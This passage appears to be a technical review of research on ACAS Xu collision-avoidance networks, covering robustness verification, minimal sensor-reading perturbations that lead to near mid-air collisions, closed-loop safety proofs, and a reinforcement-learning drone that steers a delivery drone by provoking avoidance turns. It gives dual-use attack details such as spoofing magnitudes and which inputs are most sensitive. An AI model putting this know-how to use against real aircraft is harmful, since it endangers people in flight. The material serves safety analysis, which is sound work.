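Suppose the table scores "strong left" at 10.0, "strong right" at 10.2 and "clear of conflict" at 300 (invented numbers). Changing the advisory from left to right worsens the score by 0.2, while changing it to "clear of conflict" worsens it by 290. A robustness test counts each as one changed advisory. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the score differences for their counterexamples, so readers must rely on the experts' judgement.

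That judgement does not always hold when an attacker causes the error. A reading just across a border does little harm if the true state is also near the border, but a large perturbation can move the reading there from a state where one advisory is much better than the other. A network may also put a border in the wrong place, where its own scores for the two advisories are nearly equal but the table's are not. Finally, the table's scores hold only if the system chooses the best advisory at every later step. An attacker who reverses the turn each second prevents this, and the ownship flies roughly straight ahead even though each reversal changes the score very little on its own.

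The experts' term "small-range" is also unclear. The remark supports their conclusion if they meant that the misclassified area was small, but it is less reassuring if they meant that the intruder was close, since the system would have little time to correct a wrong turn.

### Finding the smallest change

Reluplex returns any counterexample in the box, which may be far from the smallest. Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, built a tool that looks for the cheapest one and chooses which inputs to alter. They wrote the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

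minimise Σ cᵢ |Δxᵢ|

subject to: the equations of the network, applied to the input x + Δx

the target advisory has the lowest score

each Δxᵢ stays within its limits

The weight cᵢ represents how hard it is for the attacker to alter input i. The program uses integer variables to model the hidden units. It expresses each unit's weighted sum as p − s, where p and s are nonnegative and a binary variable forces one of them to zero. The unit's output is p.

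The following one-unit network, with invented numbers, shows the calculation. The scaled distance is 0.30 and the scaled bearing is 0.10. "Right" always scores 0.30, and "left" scores

max(0, 2 × bearing − distance + 0.25) = 0.15

Left has the lower score, so the aircraft turns left. To make it turn right, the attacker must raise the score for left above 0.30. If the switch is "inactive", that score is 0 and no attack exists. If the switch is "active", the attacker can raise the bearing by slightly more than 0.075 or lower the distance by slightly more than 0.15. When both inputs have the same weight, the program alters the bearing. When a change in bearing is weighted three times as heavily, the weighted changes are 0.225 for bearing and 0.15 for distance, so the program alters the distance.

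Kashyap and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can change only the inputs, and they concede that the weights of a collision avoidance system would be difficult to obtain. In the main experiment on ACAS Xu, the program tried to give a chosen wrong advisory the lowest score:

| Inputs changed | Attempts | Successes | Mean time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 100 s |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 549 s |
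| 3 | 40 | 12 | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 5,030 s |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 7,229 s |

These attacks succeeded in 33 of 140 attempts. Another 2 of 16 succeeded when the attacker also specified which advisory should come second. The paper's introduction rounds the total up to about 40. On HCAS, a related set of collision avoidance networks with half as many units per layer, 20 of 28 attempts succeeded. When the attacker specified a complete ranking of the advisories, every attempt on either system failed.

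These success rates probably describe a single encounter. There are 5 ways to choose one of the five inputs, 10 ways to choose two, 10 to choose three and 5 to choose four. Multiplying these by the four wrong advisories gives exactly the 20, 40, 40 and 20 attempts in the table. The rates would then measure how many combinations of inputs and wrong advisories worked in one situation, not how often an aircraft would be vulnerable.

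The last row is inconsistent because there is only one way to choose all five inputs, which should give 4 attempts, not 20. If 4 is correct, the attacker could reach two of the four wrong advisories. If 20 is correct, the solver must have missed some attacks, since any change to four inputs is also a permitted change to five. Kashyap and colleagues mention that the solver often ran out of time on complex networks.

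The results give a limit of 5 on each input change, without a unit, but not the size of any successful change. Kashyap and colleagues describe the network as normalising its own inputs, so the solver presumably altered the raw values, which for ACAS Xu are in feet, radians and feet per second. A limit of 5 would then allow a distance error of only 5 feet but an angle error of 286 degrees, enough to place the intruder at almost any bearing. If the limit applied to scaled inputs instead, it would be five times their full range and would restrict nothing. In either case, the experiment does not establish that small changes were enough to alter the advisory.

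The objective has a similar problem because, with equal weights, it adds feet to radians. Moving the intruder by one foot then counts as much as rotating it by 57 degrees, so the smallest change by this measure may not be the least noticeable.

Units may also explain why Kashyap and colleagues found a network that controls insulin doses much easier to attack than the ACAS Xu network. They suggest that normalisation in the ACAS Xu network hides small perturbations. But the 5-foot limit on perturbations is less than one ten-thousandth of the distance range, and a limit that tight would protect most networks.

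An attacker could not run this program during an encounter, because even the one-input attacks took 100 seconds on average and a collision avoidance system has about a minute to act. An attacker would have to prepare the changes in advance or use a gradient method, which is much faster but does not guarantee the smallest change.

### A changed advisory, a broken rule and an unsafe manoeuvre

A changed advisory is not the same as a violation of a written safety property, and neither is the same as a manoeuvre that brings two aircraft too close. Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties, φ1 to φ10, each of which restricts the network's output over some region of inputs. None of them involves a false reading. Three of them show how far the properties can diverge from danger:

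| Property | Situation | Rule | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | Intruder more than 55,900 ft away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" must not have the worst score | 35 of 36 networks broke it |
| φ3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead and approaching, both aircraft fast | "Clear of conflict" must not have the best score | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| φ8 | Intruder behind, 100 s until loss of vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" must have the best score | The one network tested broke it |

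The violations of φ2 were acceptable. The networks favour the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away, which is unnecessary but not dangerous. The violation of φ8 is the previously mentioned disagreement with the table. It is a real fault, which Katz and colleagues planned to correct by retraining, but the system would still have had another 100 seconds to choose a better advisory.

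Satisfying a property does not guarantee a safe manoeuvre. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that φ3 rules out one advisory without requiring the right one, so a turn in the wrong direction satisfies it. The property is weaker still because it applies to aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, which are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship about 20 feet to the side.

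A false reading can also cause an unsafe manoeuvre even when the network satisfies all ten properties. Suppose an intruder is 5,000 feet ahead and an attacker makes it appear to be 50,000 feet away and off to one side. The network outputs "clear of conflict", which is correct for the reported position, and the ownship keeps flying towards the intruder.

The same gap limits a repair that Leino and colleagues propose. They report that 36 of the 45 networks break at least one property, and add a final layer that reorders the scores whenever a property requires it. The layer enforces nine of the ten properties on all 45 networks and takes about a quarter of a millisecond. It never changed the top advisory in 5,000 random test states per network, which suggests that violations serious enough to affect the manoeuvre are rare. But the layer applies the properties to the reported state, so it would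 do nothing in the example above.

### What current tools can settle

Checking the written properties is now fast. An annual competition for verification tools turns the ten properties into 186 queries about the 45 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 116 seconds for each query, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. In the runtimes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), one tool took just under 3 seconds for each of a dozen consecutive proofs. These appear to be proofs of φ1, which took Reluplex an average of 2.7 hours per network in 2017.

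Another benchmark in the 2026 competition converts the networks in ACAS Xu and other queries into equivalent networks that are harder to verify. Its designers argue that many older queries no longer distinguish between modern tools because they have become too easy or too hard.

Border cases also arise in the competition. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample extremely close to a border may be valid or invalid depending on how a computer rounds its arithmetic. The rules now require the input to satisfy the query exactly, but they do not penalise a tool if the output misses by up to 0.0001. When the outputs for two advisories are that close, the choice between them can depend on the software that runs the network.

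A yes-or-no result does not distinguish a violation at one point from a violation across half the region. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, and applies it to φ2. However, the paper describes the output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the best score, whereas the original property is violated when "clear of conflict" has the worst score. The reported probabilities may therefore refer to a different property.

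Global robustness extends robustness from single points to all pairs of nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that handles networks with six layers of 50 units, the size of an ACAS Xu network. Earlier tools for the same kind of property could handle only about 15 units.

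The simplest form of global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to produce the same output. No network that gives more than one advisory can meet this requirement, because inputs on opposite sides of a border get different advisories however close they are. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply it only when the network has high confidence in both outputs. This resembles the experts' argument about border cases, but the confidence comes from the network's own scores, so a network that has put a border in the wrong place can give a wrong advisory with high confidence. Measuring how much worse the other advisory would have been requires the table or a simulation of the encounter.

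## Sequences of false readings that lead ACAS Xu networks into a collision

An aircraft that turns the wrong way for one second can usually turn back, so an attacker who wants a collision has to keep misleading the network, preferably with errors small enough that the false readings look real. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (2024), Krish, Mata and colleagues calculated how small those errors can be. Their method finds a series of false readings, one per second, that takes an aircraft from a safe encounter to an NMAC, defined here as a pass closer than 500 feet, and proves that no series with smaller errors leads to the same collision.

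### Searching backward from the collision

The search starts at a collision and works back in time. Both speeds are constant and each advisory sets the turn rate for one second, so for each advisory the aircraft could have come from only one state. The program then scores each step by the smallest error in the reading that would have made the network give that advisory in the earlier state. The score is zero if the true reading would have done so.

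To find that error, Krish and colleagues used nnenum, a verification tool that does the same job as Reluplex. They ran it repeatedly, narrowing the gap between a box of readings too small to include one that produces the advisory and a box large enough to contain one, until they knew the threshold to within 0.01% of each input's range (about 6 feet for distance).

Repeating this for each earlier state builds a tree. The collision is the root, each branch is an advisory, and each path is a possible history of the encounter. With five possible advisories each second, a 30-second encounter has about 10²¹ histories, too many to list, so the program always extends the path that requires the least change to the readings. It stops when it reaches a state followed by two "clear of conflict" advisories in a row, which counts as a safe start. The researchers kept only the starts from which the aircraft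 would have passed safely on accurate readings.

The cost of a path is its largest single error, with each input measured as a fraction of its range:

cost = max over steps t and inputs i of |δᵢ(t)| / rangeᵢ

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a collision could have followed either a left turn or a right turn. The network would have turned left without any error in its readings, while the right turn needs an error of 0.7%. The program therefore follows the left branch, where the next two steps back need errors of 0.4% and 0.6% and lead to a safe start. It returns this path, whose largest error is 0.6%. It never explores the right branch, even if that branch would have reached a safe start with no further errors. In that case, an attacker who could get away with an error of 0.7% would need one false reading on the right branch, compared with two on the returned path.

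### Where the guarantee applies

To prove that this finds the minimum, suppose the program returns a path of cost D when another path to the same collision costs less. Every step on the other path then costs less than D. The program always opens the cheapest step available, so it would have opened all of those steps before the step that cost D. It would therefore have reached the other path's safe start first and stopped there, which contradicts the assumption.

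By the same reasoning, even an unfinished search can rule out small errors. If the program has explored every step that requires an error of up to 0.4% without reaching a safe starting state, no series of errors below 0.4% can cause that collision.

The guarantee covers only one collision state at a time, however, and there are infinitely many, because the ownship can be anywhere on a circle of 500 feet around the intruder, with any heading. The researchers chose which states to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far and picks the next state from its predictions. It came close to the lowest known value after about 110 searches, while random choice needed more than 200.

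The lowest error found, 0.63%, came from a uniform grid of collision states. It lies in a region where the minimum error jumps between neighbouring states, so the Bayesian search's smoothness assumption fails there. The search did not find this value consistently and settled on the second-lowest grid value, 0.65%. Krish and colleagues call 0.63% the global minimum, but it is only an upper bound on that minimum, because a state that neither method tried could have a lower value.

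The exact minimum error for a given start can also be compared with the errors that quicker attacks need to cause a failure. The researchers made this comparison on a standard test problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where their method found a failure at an error of 1.6%. The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues, whose timing rule Wang and colleagues used against SafeDQN-X, first succeeded at 14.7%. The trained adversary from the 2021 work on learned optimal adversaries first succeeded at 1.65%. If the same gap exists for aircraft, a controller that withstands a timed gradient attack may still fail under errors a ninth as large.

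### What 0.63% means in feet and degrees

For the most fragile collision state, the required error is 0.6336% of the input range for distance and bearing, and 0.6328% for relative heading. The distance input runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, so the distance error is 385 feet. The angles span a full circle, so each angle error is about 0.0398 radians, or 2.3 degrees. Krish and colleagues print 0.0398 with a degree sign, which is a misprint. Elsewhere in the paper they give a 1.3785% error in bearing as 4.96, which is correct in degrees and confirms that the percentages refer to a full circle. Reading the misprinted figure as degrees would make the network seem nearly sixty times more fragile than it is.

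The distance error of up to 385 feet is smaller than the 500-foot collision radius, but angle errors matter more when the intruder is far away. A bearing error of 0.0398 radians moves the intruder's apparent position sideways by about 4% of its distance, or 400 feet at 10,000 feet and 1,200 feet at 30,000 feet. Beyond about 12,600 feet, the sideways error alone exceeds the collision radius. At 1,000 feet, the distance error dominates, and the network may receive any distance from 615 to 1,385 feet. An attack that changes each input by "under 1%" of its range can therefore cause position errors that are large by the standards of collision avoidance.

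The experiment's fixed speeds also need checking, because the paper lists 800 for the ownship and 5,000 for the intruder, without units. The networks take speeds in feet per second, and their range for the intruder ends at 1,200. A speed of 5,000 feet per second is about 3,000 knots, so the intended figure was probably 500. If the researchers did use 5,000, the input was far outside the range of the training data, and the results would have little bearing on normal encounters.

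In either case, the minimum applies to a single pair of speeds and to an attacker who could not falsify the speed readings. Letting the attacker falsify them too could lower the minimum but not raise it, since every attack that worked before would still be available.

### Which readings are most sensitive

Krish and colleagues repeated the search with some inputs protected from error. The percentages below are theirs, and the values in physical units are calculated from the ranges above.

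| Inputs with errors | Smallest error found | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, bearing and heading | 0.63% | 385 ft, 2.3° and 2.3° |
| Bearing and heading | 0.85% | 3.1° and 3.0° |
| Distance and bearing | 1.30% | 787 ft and 4.6° |
| Bearing only | 1.38% | 5.0° |
| Distance and heading | 2.14% | 1,301 ft and 7.7° |
| Heading only | 2.25% | 8.1° |
| Distance only | over 10% | over 6,076 ft |

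The networks are most sensitive to errors in bearing. If a designer could guarantee an accurate bearing, the attacker would need errors more than three times as large in the other two inputs. Guaranteeing an accurate distance would help much less, because the attacker could still succeed with errors of about 3 degrees in the two angles.

A likely reason is that the choice between left and right depends mainly on which side the intruder will pass, which is largely determined by its bearing and relative heading. A wrong distance makes the intruder seem nearer or farther along the same line. That may change when the turn starts, but is less likely to reverse its direction.

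The researchers suggest using such results to decide which sensors to protect first. This is reasonable if separate sensors supply the inputs. But an aircraft may calculate both distance and bearing from one reported position, in which case protecting one means protecting both.

### Why the errors have to continue

Most of the paths to a collision needed errors in more than 75% of their steps, and none worked with a single false reading. This is largely because a turn takes several seconds to move an aircraft far off its path. At 800 feet per second, a strong turn moves the ownship only 21 feet to the side in one second, but about 520 feet in five seconds and 2,050 feet in ten. The network can easily recover from a one-second error, but a ten-second error can eliminate the whole distance by which the aircraft would have missed each other.

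This also explains how a distance error of 385 feet can cause a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed much farther apart than that. The error only has to keep the network on the wrong side of a border between advisories while the aircraft's own turns close the gap.

The largest error on a path tended to come near the end. As the intruder gets closer, the gap between the network's scores for the correct advisory and the others widens, so the attacker has to falsify the reading by more to change the advisory.

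This attack requires a sequence of errors that ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to produce. If a random error had a 50% chance of producing the advisory the attacker needs at each step (a generous assumption), and the path required 15 such steps, noise would produce the full sequence about once in 33,000 encounters. Krish and colleagues present their bound as protection against both noise and attackers, and it is valid for both. But errors above the bound are much more dangerous when an attacker chooses them each second than when they are random.

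The finding about single readings is narrow because the search minimises the largest error, not the number of errors. It therefore selects twenty small errors over one slightly larger one, as in the invented example above. One much larger false reading might still cause a collision, particularly if the network then repeats the wrong advisory, but the experiment did not cover such cases.

A series of false readings found for one controller may also fail against another. The researchers tested a second task, in which a learned controller keeps a wingman in formation behind a lead aircraft. Because their method needs a fixed list of actions, they trained a version with 16 combinations of rudder and throttle, and found collisions (a distance below 150 feet) with errors of about 7%. When they fed the same false readings to the original controller, which can choose any combination, the two aircraft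 came closer together but never collided.

### Collisions with accurate readings

The networks can also lead aircraft into an NMAC without false readings. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) gave the 45 networks perfect readings and assumed that the intruder flew straight at constant speed and the ownship obeyed every advisory instantly. They too searched backward from passes within 500 feet. The search took less than a minute to find encounters that began beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet and still ended in an NMAC.

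Many of these involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, where even an early turn might not be enough. In a more troubling case, the ownship was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network's advisory turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship and the bearing jumped from −π to π. The intruder had barely moved relative to the ownship, but the bearing input had changed by its full range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

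Such failures are rare in random tests. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, an average of 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters ended in an NMAC. For these encounters the smallest harmful error is zero, so the 0.63% figure is meaningful only because Krish and colleagues excluded starts that were already unsafe. It measures how easily an attacker can make a safe encounter unsafe at one pair of speeds and does not show that smaller errors are safe everywhere.

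The troubling encounter above was a tail chase, but none of the collision paths that Krish and colleagues sampled began with one aircraft following the other. The difference in speeds may well explain why the two studies differ on this.

### A safety proof for networks that are not locally robust

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) reached a more reassuring result in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version of the system for small drones. Each network had five layers of 30 units, half as many units in total as an ACAS Xu network.

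They first tested local robustness in blocks of input space where the table gives a single advisory, leaving out the borders between advisories. They skipped the five networks whose training data contained only "clear of conflict". Of the other 45, the median network gave a provably correct advisory in 99.66% of the volume tested, and the worst did so in 67.03%. Every network tested gave a wrong advisory for some inputs.

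They then analysed whole encounters with a method from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It works as follows:

1. Divide all possible encounter states into small cells.
2. Use a verification tool to list every advisory that the network can give anywhere in each cell.
3. Assume that any advisory on a cell's list can occur at any point in that cell.
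4. Calculate which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
5. Repeat until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and check whether any reachable cell lies within 500 feet horizontally.

The third step makes the aircraft in the calculation behave at least as badly as the real one, so if no collision occurs in the calculation, none can occur in the real system. The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million, Irfan and colleagues proved that the intruder would be at least 1,000 feet away horizontally when vertical separation was lost. For the original table, the same method could guarantee only 781 feet.

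The proof assumes that the ownship flies at 186 feet per second, the intruder flies at 142, and the intruder never turns. The paper describes a strong advisory as a turn of 3 degrees per second, but the calculation uses 3.5, which makes it easier to escape. When turn rates could deviate by 0.1 degrees per second, the proof still guaranteed 819 feet of separation, but at 0.2 the guarantee fell to 475 feet and the proof failed. When both aircraft started at the same altitude and far apart, the proof held for deviations of up to 0.5.

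The network always received the true state in these tests. The third step happens to make the proof tolerate some false readings. Because it allows any advisory from anywhere in a cell, it also covers a false reading that stays in the same cell as the true state. The cells were 1 degree wide in heading and, on average, about 220 by 255 feet in position, with smaller ones near the ownship. This margin is not dependable, because a tiny error can move the reading into the next cell when the true state is close to an edge.

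Julian and Kochenderfer tried to include reading errors, using similar networks for an ownship at 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. With accurate readings, they proved that the two aircraft would stay at least 1,046 feet apart. They then enlarged each cell to allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, and the proof failed. In many of the enlarged cells, the networks could advise either "strong left" or "strong right", whatever the previous advisory had been, so in the calculation the ownship could keep reversing its turn until it reached the intruder.

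That failure does not prove that a real collision is possible, because the calculation allows more than the network can do. But 5% is close to the 4% sideways error in the attack that Krish and colleagues found, and an attacker could use the mechanism. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily or adding a rule against repeated ones.

### How both results can hold

The safety proof and the attack answer different questions. Let s₀ be the start of an encounter and δ(t) the error in the reading at second t:

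Irfan and colleagues: for every s₀, if δ(t) = 0 at all times, there is no collision.

Krish and colleagues: for some s₀ that is safe when δ(t) = 0, there are errors of at most 0.63% that cause a collision.

A single network could satisfy both statements. With accurate readings, an aircraft may fly into a small region where the network gives the wrong advisory, but it usually leaves within seconds and then receives a better one. The proof covers every such region at the chosen speeds and shows that none leads to a collision. With false readings, the wrong advisories can continue after the aircraft leaves such a region, because each second the attacker can look for a new reading, close to the true one, that produces a wrong advisory.

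Irfan and colleagues found that the networks' closed-loop behaviour avoids collisions in the encounters they analysed, even though the networks are not always locally robust. Local robustness still matters because it concerns errors in the input, and the closed-loop proof assumes there are none. The proof shows that the network's own mistakes are harmless under its assumptions, but it does not address how an attacker could exploit them.

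The two studies also use different networks and speeds, so they do not measure the same system. Speed may be the more important difference. The larger ACAS Xu networks can allow a collision at some speeds even when the readings are accurate, but they pass a closed-loop test when the ownship is slightly faster than the intruder. Bak and Tran set the ownship's speed to 200 feet per second and the intruder's to 185, rounded positions and headings to a grid, and proved in about a minute that the rounded system was safe.

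Later work on closed-loop proofs has started to account for errors in the system. The method in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) covers small perturbations in sensing, actuation and computation, but it is designed for the rounding errors of digital hardware, not for an attacker. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues have proposed a closed-loop version of the standard benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks.

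## A drone that diverts an ACAS Xu aircraft by how it flies

The closed-loop safety proofs described above assume an intruder that flies in a straight line. *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) replaces that intruder with a hostile drone that manoeuvres freely. The attacker flies close to a delivery drone that carries ACAS Xu, triggering repeated avoidance turns that steer the delivery drone to a place the attacker chooses. Throughout the attack, the delivery drone receives the attacker's true position, heading and speed.

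### The hijacking scenario

The simulator is two-dimensional and contains two drones, a target and an attacker, with no obstacles. The target flies towards a delivery zone at a constant 400 feet per second. The attacker tries to bring it to an interception zone, where someone could capture it. At each step, ACAS Xu gives one of its five advisories, and the target always obeys. A weak advisory turns the target by 0.15 radians (8.6 degrees) and a strong one by 0.3 radians (17.2 degrees). When the advisory is "clear of conflict", the target turns back towards the delivery zone by up to 0.3 radians per step.

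The attacker can change its speed by up to 200 feet per second and its heading by up to 90 degrees at each step. It observes the positions and velocities of both drones, the locations of both zones and the last advisory. A real attacker would have to guess the destination, but could probably infer the advisory by watching the target turn.

Neither drone moves much like a real aircraft. At each step the simulator adds a drone's velocity, in feet per second, to its position, so a step apparently lasts one second. If so, the target turns almost six times as fast as the 1.5 and 3 degrees per second in the table that Julian and colleagues describe. A strong advisory turns the target by 90 degrees in six steps, whereas at 3 degrees per second the turn would take 30 seconds and the target would fly 12,000 feet. The fast turns let an advisory divert the target sooner but also help it return to its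 course, so they do not clearly favour either side. The attacker clearly benefits from its own agility, because it can make a right-angle turn within one second at 1,000 feet per second. That turn would require more than 40 times the acceleration of gravity.

### How the attacker learned

Bertoin and colleagues trained the attacker by DRL, with a reward for steady progress. Let dₙ be the distance from the target to the interception zone after step n. The reward at that step is

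rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ)

if the target is closer to the interception zone than ever before and has not set a new closest distance to the delivery zone. Otherwise rₙ is 0. (The printed formula subtracts the distances in the opposite order, which would penalise progress, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

Because each reward includes the previous one, unbroken progress produces a larger total reward. If the target moves 300 feet closer in each of four steps, the rewards are 300, 600, 900 and 1,200, for a total of 3,000 before discounting. If a step without progress interrupts the same approach halfway, the rewards are 300, 600, 0, 300 and 600, for a total of 1,800. This encourages the attacker to push the target along a direct path instead of letting it drift back and forth.

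The training method, called TD3, suits actions that can take any value in a range. One network, the actor, chooses the changes in speed and heading. Two other networks, the critics, each estimate the Q-value of the actor's choice. An actor tends to exploit any action that a critic overrates, so TD3 trains both critics towards the more pessimistic estimate:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Each attacker trained for 6 million steps, or about 69 days of simulated flight. The method needs only a simulator in which ACAS Xu, or a good copy of it, responds to the attacker's moves. It does not need gradients or weights from ACAS Xu.

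### Speed and starting position

Bertoin and colleagues trained three attackers with different top speeds and tested them in 100,000 simulations with varying initial positions:

| Attacker's top speed | Compared with the target | Successful diversions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ft/s | 75% | almost none |
| 600 ft/s | 150% | 37% |
| 1,000 ft/s | 250% | 94% |

The original table gives the slowest attacker's success rate as ">1%", which is almost certainly a misprint for "<1%", since the text describes success as very rare. For the middle attacker, the text gives 34% where the table has 37%. That difference is too large to be sampling error in so many runs, but it does not affect the conclusion.

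Speed matters first because the attacker has to arrive in time. Bertoin and colleagues compared the starting positions from which each attacker succeeded with a disc centred on the delivery zone, whose radius is

R = (attacker's top speed / target's speed) × target's distance from the delivery zone

An attacker that starts inside this disc can reach the delivery zone before the target does. A target 10,000 feet from the zone arrives in 25 seconds, which gives the disc a radius of 7,500 feet for the slowest attacker, 15,000 feet for the middle one and 25,000 feet for the fastest. The two faster attackers almost always succeeded from inside their discs, and sometimes from slightly outside.

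The 37% figure therefore seems to depend mostly on how often the random starting position was too far away. An attacker who knew the delivery route could wait beside it and would probably do much better, even at 600 feet per second.

The slowest attacker almost never succeeded, even from inside its disc. It could get in the target's way, but the target flew around it, outpaced it and resumed its course. An attacker has to stay close to succeed. In one published example, the middle attacker approached at full speed, slowed to about the target's speed to steer it more precisely, and accelerated past 400 feet per second a few times to keep control. A top speed only slightly above the target's might be enough for an attacker that starts nearby, but Bertoin and colleagues tested no top speeds between 300 and 600 feet per second.

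The fastest attacker failed mainly when the target started too close to the delivery zone for the attacker to have time to act, or when the delivery zone lay between the target and the interception zone. The reward probably contributed to the second failure, because the attacker earns nothing for a step that brings the target closer to the delivery zone, and a direct path to the interception zone would include such steps. Bertoin and colleagues believe that adjusting the reward would improve the results.

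The speeds are unusually high for a delivery drone. The target flies at 273 miles per hour, and the fastest attacker reaches 682, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at sea level. A target at 68 miles per hour and an attacker at 170 would have the same speed ratio and be far easier to build. But the success rates might not carry over, because ACAS Xu responds to actual distances and times, which would not shrink with the speeds. ACAS sXu would also suit a small delivery drone better.

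### Whether the attack hit the lookup table or a network

Bertoin and colleagues describe the target as equipped with ACAS Xu, but never state whether the reported runs used the lookup tables or a substitute. According to a footnote, only members of RTCA and EUROCAE, the bodies that standardise the system, can obtain the tables, so the simulator has a mode with a surrogate model for everyone else. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the researchers, two of whom worked at Airbus, used the real tables. *Hijacking an autonomous delivery drone equipped with the ACAS-Xu system* presents a reinforcement learning benchmark based on the same kind of attack.

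If the target did use a surrogate, the attacker might have learned to exploit errors that the real table does not contain. Replaying the same attacks against the table would test this. But the faster attackers succeeded from almost everywhere within reach, which is hard to explain by scattered errors in the surrogate. They more likely exploited the ordinary avoidance turns, which a good surrogate shares with the table.

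Bertoin and colleagues' simulator models ACAS Xu as purely horizontal, but the real system can also advise a climb or descent, alone or together with a turn (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). An aircraft that sometimes avoided the attacker by changing altitude might be harder to steer towards a point on the map. Bertoin and colleagues expect the attack to still work in three dimensions, but they did not test it.

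### Why accurate readings do not prevent the diversion

In the notation used for false observations, the error δ is zero throughout this attack. Instead of changing what ACAS Xu observes, the attacker changes the true state by making a move b of its own:

s′ drawn from p(· | s, a, b)

The attacker's motion affects the distance, bearing, relative heading and intruder's speed, which are four of the five inputs to each ACAS Xu network. No perturbation bound applies to these changes, which are limited only by how fast the attacker can fly. Because the readings are all correct, the diversion would not be prevented by proving that small input errors never change an advisory, or by checking the readings for forgery.

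Bertoin and colleagues argue that ACAS Xu is vulnerable because it is predictable, always giving the same advisory in the same situation. Their experiment does not show that this is the cause, because it includes no target that varies its manoeuvres. Random choices might help when an intruder approaches head-on and either turn is safe. But when an intruder approaches from the right, most safe turns lead left, and the attacker can see which way the target turned and adjust a second later. Any system that reliably gives way to other aircraft can probably be steered to some degree, whether it uses a neural network, a table or written rules.

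The attack also diverts the drone rather than causing a collision. Bertoin and colleagues do not report how often the drones came dangerously close, and ACAS Xu may have kept them apart in every successful diversion. Its task is to prevent collisions, and nothing in the simulated drone checks whether the delivery is still on course. A real drone could treat several minutes of alerts caused by one aircraft as suspicious, then land or call its operator. Such fallback behaviour has its own risks. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (Behzadan, 2017) points out that if a drone hovers whenever it loses its radio link, an attacker can jam the link to hold it in place and capture it more easily.

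### Earlier tests with trained adversaries

The idea of steering a vehicle through its own avoidance manoeuvres is older than this experiment. In 2018, Behzadan and Munir proposed training an adversary to test collision avoidance, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. The adversary's goal could be to hit the vehicle under test, make it hit something else, or push it onto a chosen path. For the third goal, they cite a 2015 paper by Pierpaoli, Egerstedt and Rahmani on altering a drone's flight path by threatening a collision. Bertoin and colleagues pursue that goal against ACAS Xu.

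Behzadan and Munir tested only direct collisions, and with cars in a racing simulator instead of aircraft. One car had a policy trained by DRL, and the other used model-predictive control, a conventional method that plans ahead with a model of the vehicle. The results, averaged over 100 runs, were:

| Car under attack | Training episodes the adversary needed | Time to collision | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
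| Conventional controller | 470 | 22.4 s | 44.7% |
| Learned controller | 890 | 51.3 s | 46.4% |

The adversary learned to hit the conventionally controlled car in about half as many episodes as the car with the learned controller, and then hit it in less than half the time. This shows that avoiding neural networks does not protect a car from a hostile driver, but the test used only one controller of each kind on one track, so it does not show that learned controllers are safer in general.

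An example from aviation involves TCAS, the rule-based system that airliners carry today. Behzadan describes a scenario with two pairs of aircraft, one above the other, in which the aircraft in each pair are on a collision course. TCAS tells one aircraft in the upper pair to descend and one in the lower pair to climb. These manoeuvres put those two aircraft on a collision course with each other, with too little time left for another correction. Behzadan's attacker creates this situation by manipulating traffic data, but pilots could presumably also create it by deliberately flying real aircraft into the same positions.

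The developers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, also tested their prototypes against a learned adversary. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to search simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely ways to reach a near mid-air collision (NMAC). *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines an NMAC for this work as a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search treats the system under test as a black box and controls the seeds of the random number generators that drive the simulated sensors, aircraft and pilots.

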